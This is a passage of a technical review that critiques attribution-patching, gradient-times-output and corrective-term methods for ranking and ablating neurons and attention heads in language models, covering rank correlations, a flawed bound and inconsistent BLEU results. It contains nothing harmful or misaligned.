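Zhang and Wang compared rankings of attention heads by first-order estimates with rankings by exact patching. They averaged each head's absolute score over prompts and used Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated rankings have a τ of about 0. The last column converts τ into the share of pairs in the wrong order, assuming no ties:

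| Model | Task | Heads | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | Names | 384 | 0.350 | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Names | 1,024 | 0.409 | 29.6% |
| GPT-2 | Names | 144 | 0.568 | 21.6% |
| Pythia-410M | Greater-Than | 384 | 0.582 | 20.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Names | 208 | 0.650 | 17.5% |
| GPT-2 | Greater-Than | 144 | 0.687 | 15.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Facts | 208 | 0.719 | 14.1% |

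Zhang and Wang call these rankings strong, which overstates the results in the first two rows. However, τ gives every pair equal weight, and many of the reversed pairs may be heads with almost no effect, whose order hardly matters. The second-order term removed most of the error in typical head scores but changed τ by no more than 0.015 in the six cases where Zhang and Wang report both values. Most of the reversals therefore seem to have a cause other than the error that this term removed.

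One reversal that does matter involves L4H11, the GPT-2 head that ranks 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, behind at least 20 heads with smaller effects. Adding the second-order term moves it up to 12th. On this task, the estimated top 20 contains every head in the true top 20 except L4H11. A researcher would have a nearly complete list of the important heads, but no hint that the 7th most important was absent. Another measure in the same paper gives the estimated top ten for this task a perfect score, which is incompatible with L4H11 ranking 27th, so the exact ranks may depend on how Zhang and Wang selected or averaged the prompts.

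Testing more prompts would not necessarily reveal such a head. In an example on GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and that a component's error tended to recur across prompts of the same task. If L4H11 follows this pattern, averaging over more prompts will leave it ranked too low.

Zhang and Wang report no rank correlations for neurons. Their median errors of 4% to 6% for neuron outputs suggest that the ranking is fairly accurate, because if two scores are each within 5% of the truth, their order can be wrong only when the true effects differ by less than about 10%. But half of the neurons have larger errors, and a few of those could be as badly misplaced as L4H11.

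### How scores change after ablation in earlier layers

A good ranking of single effects can still select a bad set, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Song and colleagues tested how much the scores depend on other ablations, using Phi-2 and questions from TruthfulQA. For each layer, they added up the GxO scores of all the neurons or heads. They then ablated neurons in the earlier layers, recomputed the scores in the current layer and added them up again. Their chart shows the relative difference between the two sums:

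$$\frac{\left|\sum_j s'_j - \sum_j s_j\right|}{\left|\sum_j s_j\right|},$$

where $s_j$ is a neuron's original score and $s'_j$ its recomputed score. The vertical axis runs to 500%. The change was much larger for MLP neurons than for heads, and it grew as the activation ratio rose, which means that it was largest when they ablated the fewest neurons.

This is direct evidence that ablation in earlier layers changes the scores in later ones, but a change in the sum of the scores does not reliably indicate a change in their ranking. If ablation changes two neurons' scores from 1 and 2 to 2 and 1, the order reverses and the sum stays the same. If it changes them to 10 and 20, the sum rises by 900% and the order stays the same.

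Large percentages can also come from cancellation between positive and negative scores. Scores of 5 and −4.9 add up to 0.1. If they change to 5.1 and −4.6, the sum rises by 400% to 0.5, although neither score has changed by more than about 6%. A layer with thousands of positive and negative scores could easily have a small sum relative to the scores in it.

Song and colleagues explain the upward trend by rank positions. They argue that when only a few neurons are removed, errors can easily change which neurons have the lowest scores. This is a reasonable claim about which neurons are chosen. In the evenly spread example, the 41 wrong choices make up 4% of the 1,024 neurons removed at an activation ratio of 90%, but only 0.6% of the 7,168 removed at 30%. Their argument doesn't explain the chart, however, because the sums contain no information about ranks. For the same reason, the larger number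 of MLP neurons can't explain their larger changes in the way Song and colleagues suggest.

The trend is odd because ablating fewer neurons should normally disturb the later layers less, and at an activation ratio of 100%, where no neurons are ablated, the change has to be zero. Cancellation can't explain the trend, because the denominator comes from the intact network and is the same at every ratio. Perhaps heavy ablation pushes all the later scores towards zero, which would limit the change to about 100%, while lighter ablation leaves the network active enough for the sums to grow several times over. The chart might also mistakenly show the share of ablated neurons on its horizontal axis. Its trend is therefore weak evidence that light ablation leads to worse choices.

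Song and colleagues separately counted how many neurons' scores fell after the ablation. The share was between 94.0% and 95.1% at every activation ratio they list, from 10% to 90%. Most scores therefore moved in the same direction, but this preserves their order only if the changes are also similar in size, which the count does not measure. They also map the heads they would switch off with and without these errors, at activation ratios of 20% and 80%, but do not report how many differ. A rank correlation between the old and new scores within each layer would measure the distortion directly, as would the overlap between the two sets of neurons selected.

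### Does GxO choose better than output size?

The practical test is how well the model works after ablation. Song and colleagues had each model answer TruthfulQA questions with only some of its neurons and heads switched on, and compared the answers with reference answers using BLEU. These are the scores at an activation ratio of 50%. "Output size" means ranking neurons by the absolute value of their outputs.

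| Model | Output size | Absolute GxO | IG | GxO | Intact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 25.3 | 23.7 | 23.4 | 22.5 | 33.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.58 | 10.08 | – | 4.2 | 26.52 |
| Gemma-2B | 6.95 | 3.06 | 1.56 | 0.96 | 10.72 |
| MobiLlama-0.5B | 2.86 | 2.55 | 1.48 | 1.07 | 5.45 |

In the table, output size does best and GxO worst in all four models. The gradient alone, omitted from the table, does even worse, with 5.3 on Phi-2 and 1.39 on Llama-3-8B. These results contradict the paper's general claim that attribution scores preserve more accuracy than output size at the same activation ratio, especially when the ratio is low.

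The statement is correct at some ratios. On Phi-2, GxO beats output size at 10% (15.7 against 10.5), narrowly at 20%, and at 90% (31.4 against 24.0), but does worse at every ratio from 30% to 80%. On Llama-3-8B, it does better only at 10% and 90%, and at 80% it scores 7.78 against 16.97 for output size.

The chart accompanying the statement seems to come from different data. It shows BLEU scores for Phi-2 on TruthfulQA on an axis that reaches 100, although the intact Phi-2 scores only 33.9 in the main results. Scores that high fit the 2024 experiments, in which Song and colleagues used the intact model's own answers as the reference. In those experiments, GxO beat output size on Phi-2 by 71.8 to 62.2 at an activation ratio of 50%, but lost at 80%. Results for the other models were mixed even in those experiments. At 50%, GxO won by 83.6 to 69.2 on Phi-1.5 but lost by 19.5 to 6.5 on MobiLlama-0.5B.

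The choice of reference answers can't explain the whole disagreement between the two versions. When Song and colleagues ablated half of the attention heads in Phi-2 and left the MLP neurons alone, GxO scored 97.0 in the 2024 paper and the intact model scored 98.0. In the same kind of test in the 2026 paper, GxO scored 17.0 and the intact model scored 33.9. Answers that almost match the intact model's should overlap with the reference answers about as much as the intact model's do, so something else must have changed. Answer length may be part of it. According to the 2024 paper, most outputs were one or two words long, while the sample answers in the 2026 paper are several sentences long.

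BLEU is also a rough measure for this purpose. In one of the 2026 samples, about when to report a missing person, a fluent answer at an activation ratio of 70% scored 4.62, while one at 50% scored 6.01 despite breaking into gibberish partway through. The paper gives no margins of error for its averages over questions, so the 2.8-point gap on Phi-2 may mean little, but the 9.4-point gap on Llama-3-8B is harder to dismiss.

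Output size also did better than GxO on Phi-2's two other benchmarks when half the neurons and heads were ablated. It scored 2.95 against 2.32 on writing headlines and 11.7 against 10.2 on rephrasing questions. The intact model scored 11.2 on rephrasing, less than the model ablated by output size, so that benchmark barely measures the damage from ablation.

### What could make GxO choose badly

Song and colleagues defend removing the neurons with the most negative scores first by arguing that these neurons are redundant and that a model can improve without them. Some of their results at an activation ratio of 90% are consistent with this. GxO scores 11.8 on Gemma-2B, above the intact model's 10.72, and it outperforms absolute GxO on Phi-2 (31.4 against 24.8) and Llama-3-8B (20.73 against 18.35).

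At lower activation ratios, the signed ranking removes more of the neurons with negative scores. If scores are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and half of the neurons are removed, it removes every neuron with a negative score, and these have an average absolute score of 0.5. A ranking by absolute value removes the half closest to zero, with an average absolute score of 0.25. On Llama-3-8B at 50%, ignoring the sign raises BLEU from 4.2 to 10.08, which closes almost two-thirds of the gap between GxO and ranking by output size. In a classification test on Qwen2.5-7B, the difference is large even at 90%, with an accuracy of 0.66 for absolute GxO and 0.41 for GxO. The same model's translation results can't be used for this comparison because the figures for the two scores are identical at four consecutive activation ratios, which looks like a copying error.

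The harm from the signed rule is hard to separate from interaction. Here $F$ is the log-probability of the next token, which can never exceed 0. If the intact model gives the token a probability of 0.6, then $F = -0.51$, and no ablation can raise $F$ by more than 0.51. If 3,000 neurons each have a single-ablation effect of exactly −0.001, ablating any one of them alone raises $F$ by 0.001. These effects add up to a predicted rise of 3, so interaction must cancel at least 2.49 of it when all the neurons are removed together, even though each score is correct.

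Interaction could also explain why output size works well without a gradient. The interaction terms in the expansion of the joint effect contain products of neuron outputs, so they tend to be small if all the ablated neurons have small outputs. GxO, however, can give a low score to a neuron with a large output if its gradient is small. A neuron with an output of 5 and a gradient of 0.001 scores 0.005, while one with an output of 0.1 and a gradient of 0.1 scores 0.01, so ranking by GxO removes the first neuron before the second. If the neurons' output weights have length 1 and point in perpendicular directions, removing a hundred neurons like the first moves the residual stream by a distance of 50, compared with 1 for a hundred like the second. Gradients from the intact network may be of little use after a move of 50.

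But a large output with a small gradient is also the typical case in which GxO underestimates the effect of ablating one neuron alone. Choosing to ablate such a neuron could therefore be a mistake because of curvature in that neuron's own effect, interaction with other neurons, or both. Comparing GxO with absolute GxO doesn't isolate the contribution of the sign either, since changing the rule changes which neurons are ablated together and therefore how they interact. The accuracy tables show only the combined result of these errors, so we can't use them to tell how much each one contributes.

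### An experiment that would separate the causes

Exact ablation of one layer would go a long way. At the reported 0.11 seconds per forward pass, measuring all 10,240 MLP neurons in one layer of Phi-2 would take about 19 minutes per predicted token. Researchers could then select 7,168 neurons in several ways, ablate each set and compare the damage:

| Sets to compare | Cause under test |
|---|---|
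| Lowest GxO scores and lowest exact effects, both signed | Error about single neurons |
| Lowest signed exact effects and lowest absolute exact effects | Removing negative scores first |
| Exact effects measured once and exact effects remeasured as neurons go | Interaction within the layer |

For the last comparison, they could remove the neurons in ten batches and measure the remaining ones again before each batch. This would take about 70,000 forward passes, or a little over two hours per token. A clear improvement would show that interaction had made the one-shot choice worse. A lack of improvement would not prove that interaction is harmless, because removing the lowest-scoring neurons batch by batch does not guarantee the best set. They could also calculate the size of the interaction for each set by subtracting the sum of the exact single effects from the joint effect.

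The change in the model's full set of next-token probabilities, together with the quality of complete answers, would be a fairer measure of damage than $F$ alone. The signed ranking is designed to raise $F$, so using only $F$ would give it an advantage. To measure interaction between layers, researchers could choose a set of neurons in each of two layers, ablate the sets separately and then together, and subtract the two separate effects from the joint effect.

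## A corrective term for dependence between layers

Ablating neurons in one layer changes the scores in later layers. The direct remedy is to ablate neurons one layer at a time and recompute the deeper layers' scores after each step, but this takes a new forward and backward pass for each layer. Song and colleagues instead add to each GxO score a corrective term computed from the original forward and backward passes. This raises accuracy considerably in most of their experiments. However, their proof does not hold for real transformers, and the formula as written should rank neurons in almost exactly the same order as ranking them by output size.

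### The error that the term estimates

Take a neuron $i$ in an earlier layer and a later layer in which a fixed share of neurons will be ablated. Let $s_j$ be the later neurons' scores in the intact network and $s'_j$ their scores once neuron $i$ is gone. The outdated ranking selects a set $A$ with the lowest $s_j$, and an updated ranking would select a set $B$ with the lowest $s'_j$. Song and colleagues define the error caused by neuron $i$ as

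$$E_i = \sum_{j\in A}s'_j - \sum_{j\in B}s'_j.$$

Suppose the later layer has three neurons with scores of 1, 2 and 3, and one of them must be removed. Ablating neuron $i$ changes the scores to 1.5, 1 and 2. The outdated ranking removes the first neuron, which now scores 1.5, while the updated ranking would remove the second, which now scores 1, so the error is $1.5 - 1 = 0.5$. The error can never be negative, because $B$ has the lowest updated total by definition.

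The corrective term estimates $E_i$ and is added to neuron $i$'s own score, so a neuron whose removal would disrupt later rankings is more likely to stay on. The correction does not update the later neurons' scores, which remain out of date.

This definition has two limits even before any approximation. It sums GxO scores, so it omits interactions among the later neurons. It also describes the removal of only one earlier neuron, whereas an activation ratio of 30% removes 7,168 neurons together from each MLP layer of Phi-2. Each later layer still has only one outdated ranking, so a separate penalty for every earlier neuron can count the same mistake thousands of times.

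### From the error to an upper bound

Computing $E_i$ exactly would take a new run for every neuron, so Song and colleagues look for an upper bound that needs no reruns. They start by showing that $E_i$ is at most the change in the later layer's total score:

$$E_i \le \Big|\sum_j s_j - \sum_j s'_j\Big|.$$

This is correct if all the later scores change in the same direction. Since $A$ had the lowest total before the ablation, $E_i$ can't exceed the total change over $A$ minus the total change over $B$. The changes for neurons in both sets cancel, and if all the changes have the same sign, the difference is no larger than the change over the whole layer.

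The evidence that the changes share a sign is a count in which 94% to 95% of scores fell. But the remaining scores can break the bound, because rises and falls cancel in the total. If 95% of the scores fall by 0.01 and 5% rise by 0.19, the total doesn't change and the bound is zero, although the ranking may have changed a lot. Song and colleagues also counted the signs after ablating a share of the neurons together, while the proof requires the signs to agree after ablating just one.

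### Do the scores in two layers have the same total?

The next step replaces the later layer's total score with the earlier layer's. Let $y_j$ be the later neurons' outputs and $h$ the function from those outputs to $F$, with derivatives $h_j$. Song and colleagues claim that

$$\sum_i x_iF_i = \sum_j y_jh_j.$$

By the chain rule, the left side equals $\sum_j h_j\sum_i x_i\,\partial y_j/\partial x_i$. The proof then replaces the inner sum with $y_j$. Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions allows this if multiplying all the earlier outputs by a positive number $c$ also multiplies all the later outputs by $c$. A ReLU network without biases has this property, provided that the earlier layer affects $F$ only through the later one. Transformers break these conditions in several ways, as these small cases show:

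| Source of the mismatch | Example | Earlier total | Later total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | $y = x + 1$, $F = y$, $x = 1$ | 1 | 2 |
| GELU | $y = \mathrm{GELU}(x)$, $F = y$, $x = 1$ | 1.083 | 0.841 |
| Softmax | $y$ = attention weight at logit $x = 6$, $F = y$ | 0.015 | 0.998 |
| Normalization | $y = x/\sqrt{x^2+1}$, $F = y$, $x = 3$ | 0.095 | 0.949 |
| Gated MLP block | $y = ab$, $F = y$, $a = 2$, $b = 3$ | 12 | 6 |
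| Residual path | $y = -0.5x$, $F = x + y$, $x = 1$ | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The residual path is the most basic problem because it breaks the equality even in a completely linear network. In the proof, $F$ depends only on the later layer's outputs, but in a transformer the earlier neurons also affect the output through the residual path, which bypasses that layer. One backward pass gives the scores for every layer, so comparing the totals on a real model would be easy, but Song and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

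### A bound that is much looser than it needs to be

If the totals were equal, $E_i$ would be at most the change in the earlier layer's total score when neuron $i$ is ablated. To calculate this change, Song and colleagues assume that the ablation does not change any gradient in that layer. They call this assumption reasonable on their project page, although they also attribute the dependence between scores to the model's nonlinearity.

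With fixed gradients, only neuron $i$ contributes to the change, because no other output in its layer moves. The change is exactly $|x_iF_i|$, and there is nothing left to bound. But the proof goes on to apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths. This gives

$$E_i \le |x_i|\,\lVert\nabla F\rVert, \qquad \lVert\nabla F\rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k F_k^2},$$

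where the sum runs over all the neurons in the layer. The inequality is valid, but it brings in the gradients of neurons whose outputs have not changed. In a layer of 10,240 neurons with gradients of equal size, the result is 101 times $|x_iF_i|$. Song and colleagues describe the bound as tight. Under their own assumption, that is true for a neuron with a nonzero output only if every other neuron in the layer has a gradient of zero.

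The correction changes the ranking only because its bound is loose. Adding half of the sharper bound, $\tfrac12|x_iF_i|$, would multiply positive scores by 1.5 and negative scores by 0.5, which would not change the ranking.

If the gradients do change, the bound can also be too low. For $F = ab$ with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, ablating $a$ lowers the layer's total score from 12 to 0, but the bound $|x_i|\,\lVert\nabla F\rVert$ for $a$ is only 7.2.

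The complete bound fails in the earlier network where $d$ compensates for the loss of $a$. Neuron $a$ has an output of 2 and a gradient of 0.5, so its bound is 1. If one of the two later neurons must be removed, the outdated ranking selects $d$. Once $a$ is ablated, $d$ has a score of 1.5 and $c$ has a score of 0, so removing $d$ instead of $c$ gives an error of 1.5, which exceeds the bound. The correction doesn't change this choice, because both later neurons have a gradient of 1 and their corrected scores are 1.71 for $c$ and 0.85 for $d$.

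### Why half of the bound?

Song and colleagues chose the factor of ½ from measurements on Phi-2 with TruthfulQA. Their chart shows normalized errors between roughly 0.3 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.467. The corrected score is therefore

$$x_iF_i + \tfrac12|x_i|\,\lVert\nabla F\rVert.$$

They recommend a different factor for models whose errors have a different distribution, and suggest finding it with a small benchmark. But they report no value other than ½, so they may have used it for all their models.

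They also don't state what they divided the errors by. If it was the upper bound, the chart contradicts the proof. The squares of the ratios $|F_i|/\lVert\nabla F\rVert$ add up to 1 across a layer, so at most 11 neurons can have a ratio of 0.3 or higher. With fixed gradients, only those few neurons could cause errors of the size in the chart. Errors that large across the layer would mean that gradients change greatly after ablation. The measurements would then support the corrective term better than the proof does, because they would show errors growing with $|x_i|$ whether or not the derivation is right.

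### What the term does to a ranking

Song and colleagues rank neurons within each layer, and $\lVert\nabla F\rVert$ is the same for all of them. Writing the corrected score as

$$|x_i|\left(\tfrac12\lVert\nabla F\rVert \pm F_i\right),$$

with a plus sign for positive outputs and a minus sign for negative ones, shows how much each part matters. If all 10,240 gradients have the same size $f$, then $\tfrac12\lVert\nabla F\rVert$ is $50.6f$. The bracket is either $49.6f$ or $51.6f$, so the ranking can differ from a ranking by output size only for neurons whose outputs are within about 4% of each other.

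For example, suppose every gradient has a magnitude of 0.01. One neuron has an output of 1 and a gradient of −0.01, and another has an output of 0.9 and a gradient of 0.01. Their GxO scores are −0.010 and 0.009, so GxO removes the neuron with the larger output first. The corrected scores, 0.496 and 0.464, reverse this order, so the neuron with the smaller output is removed first.

Real gradients vary in size, but fewer than 400 of the 10,240 neurons can have a gradient larger than a twentieth of $\lVert\nabla F\rVert$. For the other 96%, the corrected score is within 10% of a constant times the neuron's output size.

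The correction also removes nearly all negative scores. A neuron's corrected score is negative only if its gradient is larger than half of $\lVert\nabla F\rVert$, and at most three neurons in an MLP layer can meet that condition. Some models do slightly better with 10% or 20% of their neurons off than with all of them on, and Song and colleagues attribute this to the removal of neurons with negative scores. If they used the formula as written, too few neurons have negative scores for this to be the explanation.

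The last MLP layer has no later neurons whose ranking could go out of date, so the error that the term is meant to correct is zero there. The formula still adds the same kind of term and changes the order in the same way. If the correction improves choices in that layer, the improvement must have some other cause. A likely cause is that the term protects neurons with large outputs and low GxO scores, whose removal can do more damage than those scores predict.

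Song and colleagues write in their appendix that they expect the term to matter more in models with more MLP neurons and more layers in sequence. The formula does not include depth, and its dependence on the number of neurons partly reflects how neurons are counted. If we replace each neuron with four identical copies that each have a quarter of its output weights, the network computes the same function, but the corrective term doubles relative to GxO.

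### Reported accuracy

These are the BLEU scores with the corrected ranking on TruthfulQA, from Song and colleagues:

| Model | 30% active | 40% active | 50% active | 60% active | 90% active | Intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 26.8 | 28.3 | 29.6 | 31.5 | 36.7 | 33.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.84 | 21.66 | 24.48 | 26.08 | 29.3 | 26.52 |
| Gemma-2B | 5.29 | 5.63 | 8.04 | 10.2 | 13.83 | 10.72 |
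| MobiLlama-0.5B | 4.07 | 4.48 | 4.63 | 4.63 | 5.01 | 5.45 |

At an activation ratio of 50%, the corrected ranking beats every other ranking tested on all four models. With it, Llama-3-8B keeps 92% of its intact score, compared with 51% when neurons are ranked by output size.

The headline claim is that models lose less than 5% with up to 70% of their neurons switched off. "5%" appears to mean five BLEU points, since Llama-3-8B loses 4.86 points, or 18% of its score, with 60% of its neurons off. Even in points, the claim fails for two models. Phi-2 loses 5.6 points with 60% off, and Gemma-2B loses 5.43 points, about half of its score, with 70% off. A five-point limit means very little for MobiLlama-0.5B, because the intact model scores only 5.45.

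If the loss must stay below 5% of the intact score, 40% of neurons can be off in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2B, and 10% in Phi-2. MobiLlama-0.5B loses more than 5% at every ratio tested. These settings save little or nothing in practice. Song and colleagues measured a forward pass of Llama-3-8B, including the time to load the model, at 6.09 seconds with 60% of neurons active and 6.22 seconds for the ordinary version, but the sparse version used more memory. The reported savings on Phi-2, about 35% in time and 43% in memory, were measured with 30% of neurons active, where BLEU falls from 33.9 to 26.8.

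The accuracy tests also use scores that a deployed system would not have. Song and colleagues recompute the scores for each generated token, which takes a full forward and backward pass before the sparse one. They acknowledge that this is impractical and propose training a small network to predict which neurons to switch off, but they give no accuracy figures for this network.

### Other tasks and the earlier version

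Song and colleagues' tables contain several exceptions to the claim in their conference slides that the corrected score is best or tied for best in every case. When half of Phi-2's neurons are turned off, output size does better than the corrected score on headlines (2.95 against 2.82) and on rephrasing questions (11.7 against 10.7). On TruthfulQA with 20% of neurons active, plain GxO does better than the corrected score (19.7 against 18.3).

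The results for Qwen2.5-7B are more mixed. On German-to-English translation, the intact model has a BLEU score of 48.68. With 90% of neurons active, the corrected ranking scores 40.60 and ranking by output size scores 23.75, but the corrected ranking falls to 13.76 with 70% active and 0.19 with 50%. When the task is to classify pairs of sentences into three categories, accuracy with 90% active equals the intact model's 0.77, but with 50% it is 0.35, about the same as guessing. The duplicated figures for other methods in the translation and MobiLlama headline results are another reason to be cautious about these comparisons.

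The correction looked stronger in the 2024 experiments, where the intact model's own answers were the reference. At an activation ratio of 50%, Song and colleagues reported 95.1 for Phi-2, whose intact score was 98.0, and 59.4 for MobiLlama-0.5B, whose intact score was 93.0. But when they ablated only attention heads in Phi-2, the correction made the choice worse at every ratio from 20% to 80%:

| Attention heads active | Output size | Corrected GxO | GxO |
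|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67.0 | 79.9 | 90.8 |
| 50% | 83.4 | 91.3 | 97.0 |
| 80% | 92.2 | 94.6 | 97.7 |

Corrected GxO lies between the other two throughout this range, as one might expect from a mixture of them. The order is different in the 2026 version of the test. With half of the heads active, Song and colleagues report 31.3 for corrected GxO, 19.4 for output size and 17.0 for GxO. They do not discuss this difference, which a change of reference answers is unlikely to explain.

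### The unexplained gap over output size

The corrected ranking and a ranking by output size give different accuracy, although they should give similar accuracy if they are nearly the same. Attention heads don't explain the difference, because it also appeared when Song and colleagues ablated only MLP neurons in Phi-2 in 2024. The corrected ranking scored 91.4 with 10% of the neurons active, while output size scored 90.3 with 80% active. According to the formula, nearly all the neurons in that 10% should also be in the 80%. Either a few neurons with unusually large gradients matter more than thousands of others, or the experiments used different rankings from the two described.

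This could have happened if the implementation calculates $\lVert\nabla F\rVert$ differently, for example as an average, which would give the GxO part much more weight. The output-size ranking could also keep the sign of each output, or combine token positions differently from the gradient-based scores. The code that Song and colleagues released with the 2024 paper is the obvious place to check.

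Other researchers' results give some reason to doubt the output-size baseline. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* introduces TEAL, which zeroes small hidden values throughout a model. The paper reports minimal loss of performance with 40% to 50% of these values zeroed in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. In the experiments by Song and colleagues, however, ranking by output size halves the score of Llama-3-8B at a similar level of sparsity. TEAL does not replicate those experiments, because it works on hidden values rather than on neurons and whole heads. A weak result for output size is also possible, since Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *WINA* that methods using only the size of hidden values have significant approximation errors.

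No other group appears to have published a replication of the corrective term. A useful replication would start by replacing ½ with a factor $\lambda$ and trying a range of values. At $\lambda = 0$ the ranking is plain GxO, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches the ranking by output size. If accuracy at a very large $\lambda$ doesn't match the output-size baseline, the two implementations differ in some way other than the formula. If it matches but accuracy is much higher at $\lambda = ½$, the few neurons whose ranks change between the two settings must be responsible, and researchers could identify and ablate them directly.

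## Other ways to reduce the error, and which error each reduces

The corrective term predicts how much an ablation will disrupt later layers. We can avoid this prediction by ablating some neurons and then recomputing the scores of the rest. Other methods improve the estimates for single neurons, and one method learns which neurons to keep together.

### Recomputing the scores layer by layer

To recompute the scores, we score the first layer on the intact network and ablate its lowest-scoring neurons. We then run the network forwards and backwards with those neurons off, score the second layer, and continue to the last layer. Each layer's scores therefore reflect how ablations in earlier layers changed its neurons' outputs and gradients. In the earlier example, where $d$ compensates for the loss of $a$, rescoring after ablating $a$ puts $c$ below $d$, so we correctly remove $c$.

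Phi-2 has 32 layers, so this takes 32 forward and 32 backward passes. Each pair of passes only has to cover the current layer and those after it, which roughly halves the work. The total is equivalent to about 50 forward passes per predicted token, compared with three for GxO. That is too much when the purpose of switching neurons off is to save computation, but it is practical for producing reference rankings.

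Removing neurons from the first layer to the last still leaves the early scores out of date, because later removals change them. Suppose two neurons in the first layer output $x = 1$ and $v = 0.7$, two in the second output $y = -0.5x$ and $w = 1$, and $F = x + v + y + w = 2.2$. We must remove one neuron from each layer. The score of $x$ is 0.5, because its gradient includes the route through $y$, and the score of $v$ is 0.7, so we remove $x$. Now $y$ outputs 0, so we remove it too, which leaves $F$ at 1.7. Removing $v$ and $y$ would have left $F$ at 2, because $x$ contributes 1 to $F$, not 0.5, once $y$ is removed.

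Recomputing scores between layers also doesn't account for interactions within a layer. If $F = \min(1, a + b)$ and both neurons output 0.9, both score 0. If we choose all the neurons to remove from the layer at once, we may remove both, and $F$ falls from 1 to 0. To prevent this, we would have to remove the neurons in batches and rescore the layer after each batch. Once $a$ is removed, the score of $b$ rises to 0.9, so we keep $b$. Ten batches per layer take ten times as much computation.

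Even removing one neuron at a time can leave the wrong neurons in place. Let $F = ab + 0.6c$, with all three outputs equal to 1. Ablating $a$ or $b$ lowers $F$ by 1 and ablating $c$ lowers it by 0.6, so the procedure removes $c$ first. If only one neuron can stay, it then removes $a$ or $b$, which reduces $F$ to 0. Keeping $c$ would have left $F$ at 0.6.

Pruning researchers have long recomputed scores between rounds of removal. Molchanov and colleagues alternated between removing feature maps and fine-tuning the network. SInGE, which Edouard Yvinec and colleagues introduced in 2022, integrates the gradient along a path towards a neuron's removal and also alternates pruning with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lets the remaining weights adapt to each removal. Sparse activation chooses different neurons for every token and does not change the weights, so good pruning results do not show how much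 rescoring alone would help.

### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang correct the estimate for a single component by adding the second-order term that first-order scores omit. For a component with a vector output, such as an attention head, this term is $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in the output and $H$ is the Hessian.

A Hessian-vector product gives $H\delta$ without computing the whole matrix. One backward pass gives the gradient, and differentiating the gradient's dot product with $\delta$ in a second backward pass gives $H\delta$. In Zhang and Wang's timings, the correction took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as first-order scores.

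The correction can make an estimate worse if the change is large. For $F(x) = e^x$ and $x = 3$, the true ablation effect is 19.1. GxO gives 60.3, and adding the second-order term gives −30.1, which is further from the true value. The multi-step version splits the change into $K$ equal steps and uses the gradient and curvature at the start of each. With five steps, the estimate is 17.8. The bound on the remaining error shrinks as $1/K^2$.

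These are Zhang and Wang's errors for the five attention heads with the largest true effects:

| Model and task | First-order | One step | Five steps | IG, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | – |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% | 32.98% |
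| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 63.91% |

On the name task, five steps remove most of the error in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubles the error, much as in the exponential example, and five steps reduce it to slightly below the first-order estimate's error.

The estimates barely improve on the factual task. Five-step correction and IG approximate the same integral in different ways, and they leave almost the same error in Pythia-410M, Gemma-2-2B (40.66% and 40.57%) and Qwen2.5-1.5B (32.06% and 31.95%). Both methods have probably come close to the true integral, so curvature is unlikely to cause most of the remaining error. One possible explanation is that the estimates and the exact runs measure different quantities.

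Zhang and Wang themselves recommend ordinary attribution patching for neuron outputs, where the error is already small and the correction removes little of it. For attention heads set to zero in Gemma-2-2B, the correction lowered the median error from 18.3% to 3.8%.

### One correction per neuron, or one for all

The compute required depends on whether each neuron gets its own Hessian-vector product. If so, neurons can share the forward pass and the first backward pass, but each needs a separate second backward pass, which takes about as much compute as two forward passes. Measuring the effect of ablating a neuron exactly takes only one forward pass, so correcting every neuron this way takes more compute than measuring every effect exactly.

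Zhang and Wang also describe a cheaper version that puts the changes in all components into one product and reads off each component's part. For ablation, this gives neuron $i$ the score

$$x_iF_i - \tfrac12 x_i\sum_j x_jH_{ij}.$$

The sum includes the neuron's interactions with all the others, which Zhang and Wang's own definition of the correction leaves out. For $F = ab$ with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, the separate corrections are zero and both scores stay at 6, which is correct for single ablations. The combined version divides each interaction equally between the neurons, as IG over a whole layer does, so each neuron scores 3. These scores sum to 6, the effect of ablating both, but each is half the correct single-ablation effect.

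We can recover each component's own curvature from combined products by multiplying every change by +1 or −1 at random, computing one product, and repeating with new signs. The interactions cancel on average but leave noise. Zhang and colleagues measured this noise in Qwen3-8B on the name task. For each head, they divided the root of the summed squares of its interactions by the size of its own curvature. The median ratio was 5.8 among 32 heads and 77.2 among all 1,152. At a ratio of 77.2, reducing the noise to a tenth of the head's own curvature would take about 600,000 products for one prompt, while exact patching takes 1,152 runs.

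This measurement is also some of the most direct evidence that interactions matter. For a typical head, the interactions together are far larger than the curvature that a single-component correction removes. The measurement covers only attention heads and second-order terms, so the ratio could differ for neurons.

Zhang and Wang suggest saving compute by using their ratio of the second-order term to the first-order estimate to flag unreliable components, and correcting only those. On GPT-2's name task, a threshold of 0.1 kept 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute. But calculating the ratio already gives us the one-step correction, because the ratio includes the second-order term. It can therefore save compute only if we use it to choose which components get a method that needs more compute, such as a correction with several steps. For those components, a single exact run would usually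 be better than several steps.

Better estimates for single components improved some choices. On GPT-2's Greater-Than task, the estimated top five heads contained 70.1% of the true top five with first-order scores and 83.2% with five-step correction. Zhang and Wang also scored edges one at a time for the public circuit benchmark described earlier. Averaged over six combinations of model and task, the distance between the chosen set of edges and the full model fell from 0.052 with first-order scores to 0.032 with five-step correction, even though the scores ignored interactions. However, the correction made the set worse for Gemma-2-2B on the names task.

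### Measuring a sample exactly

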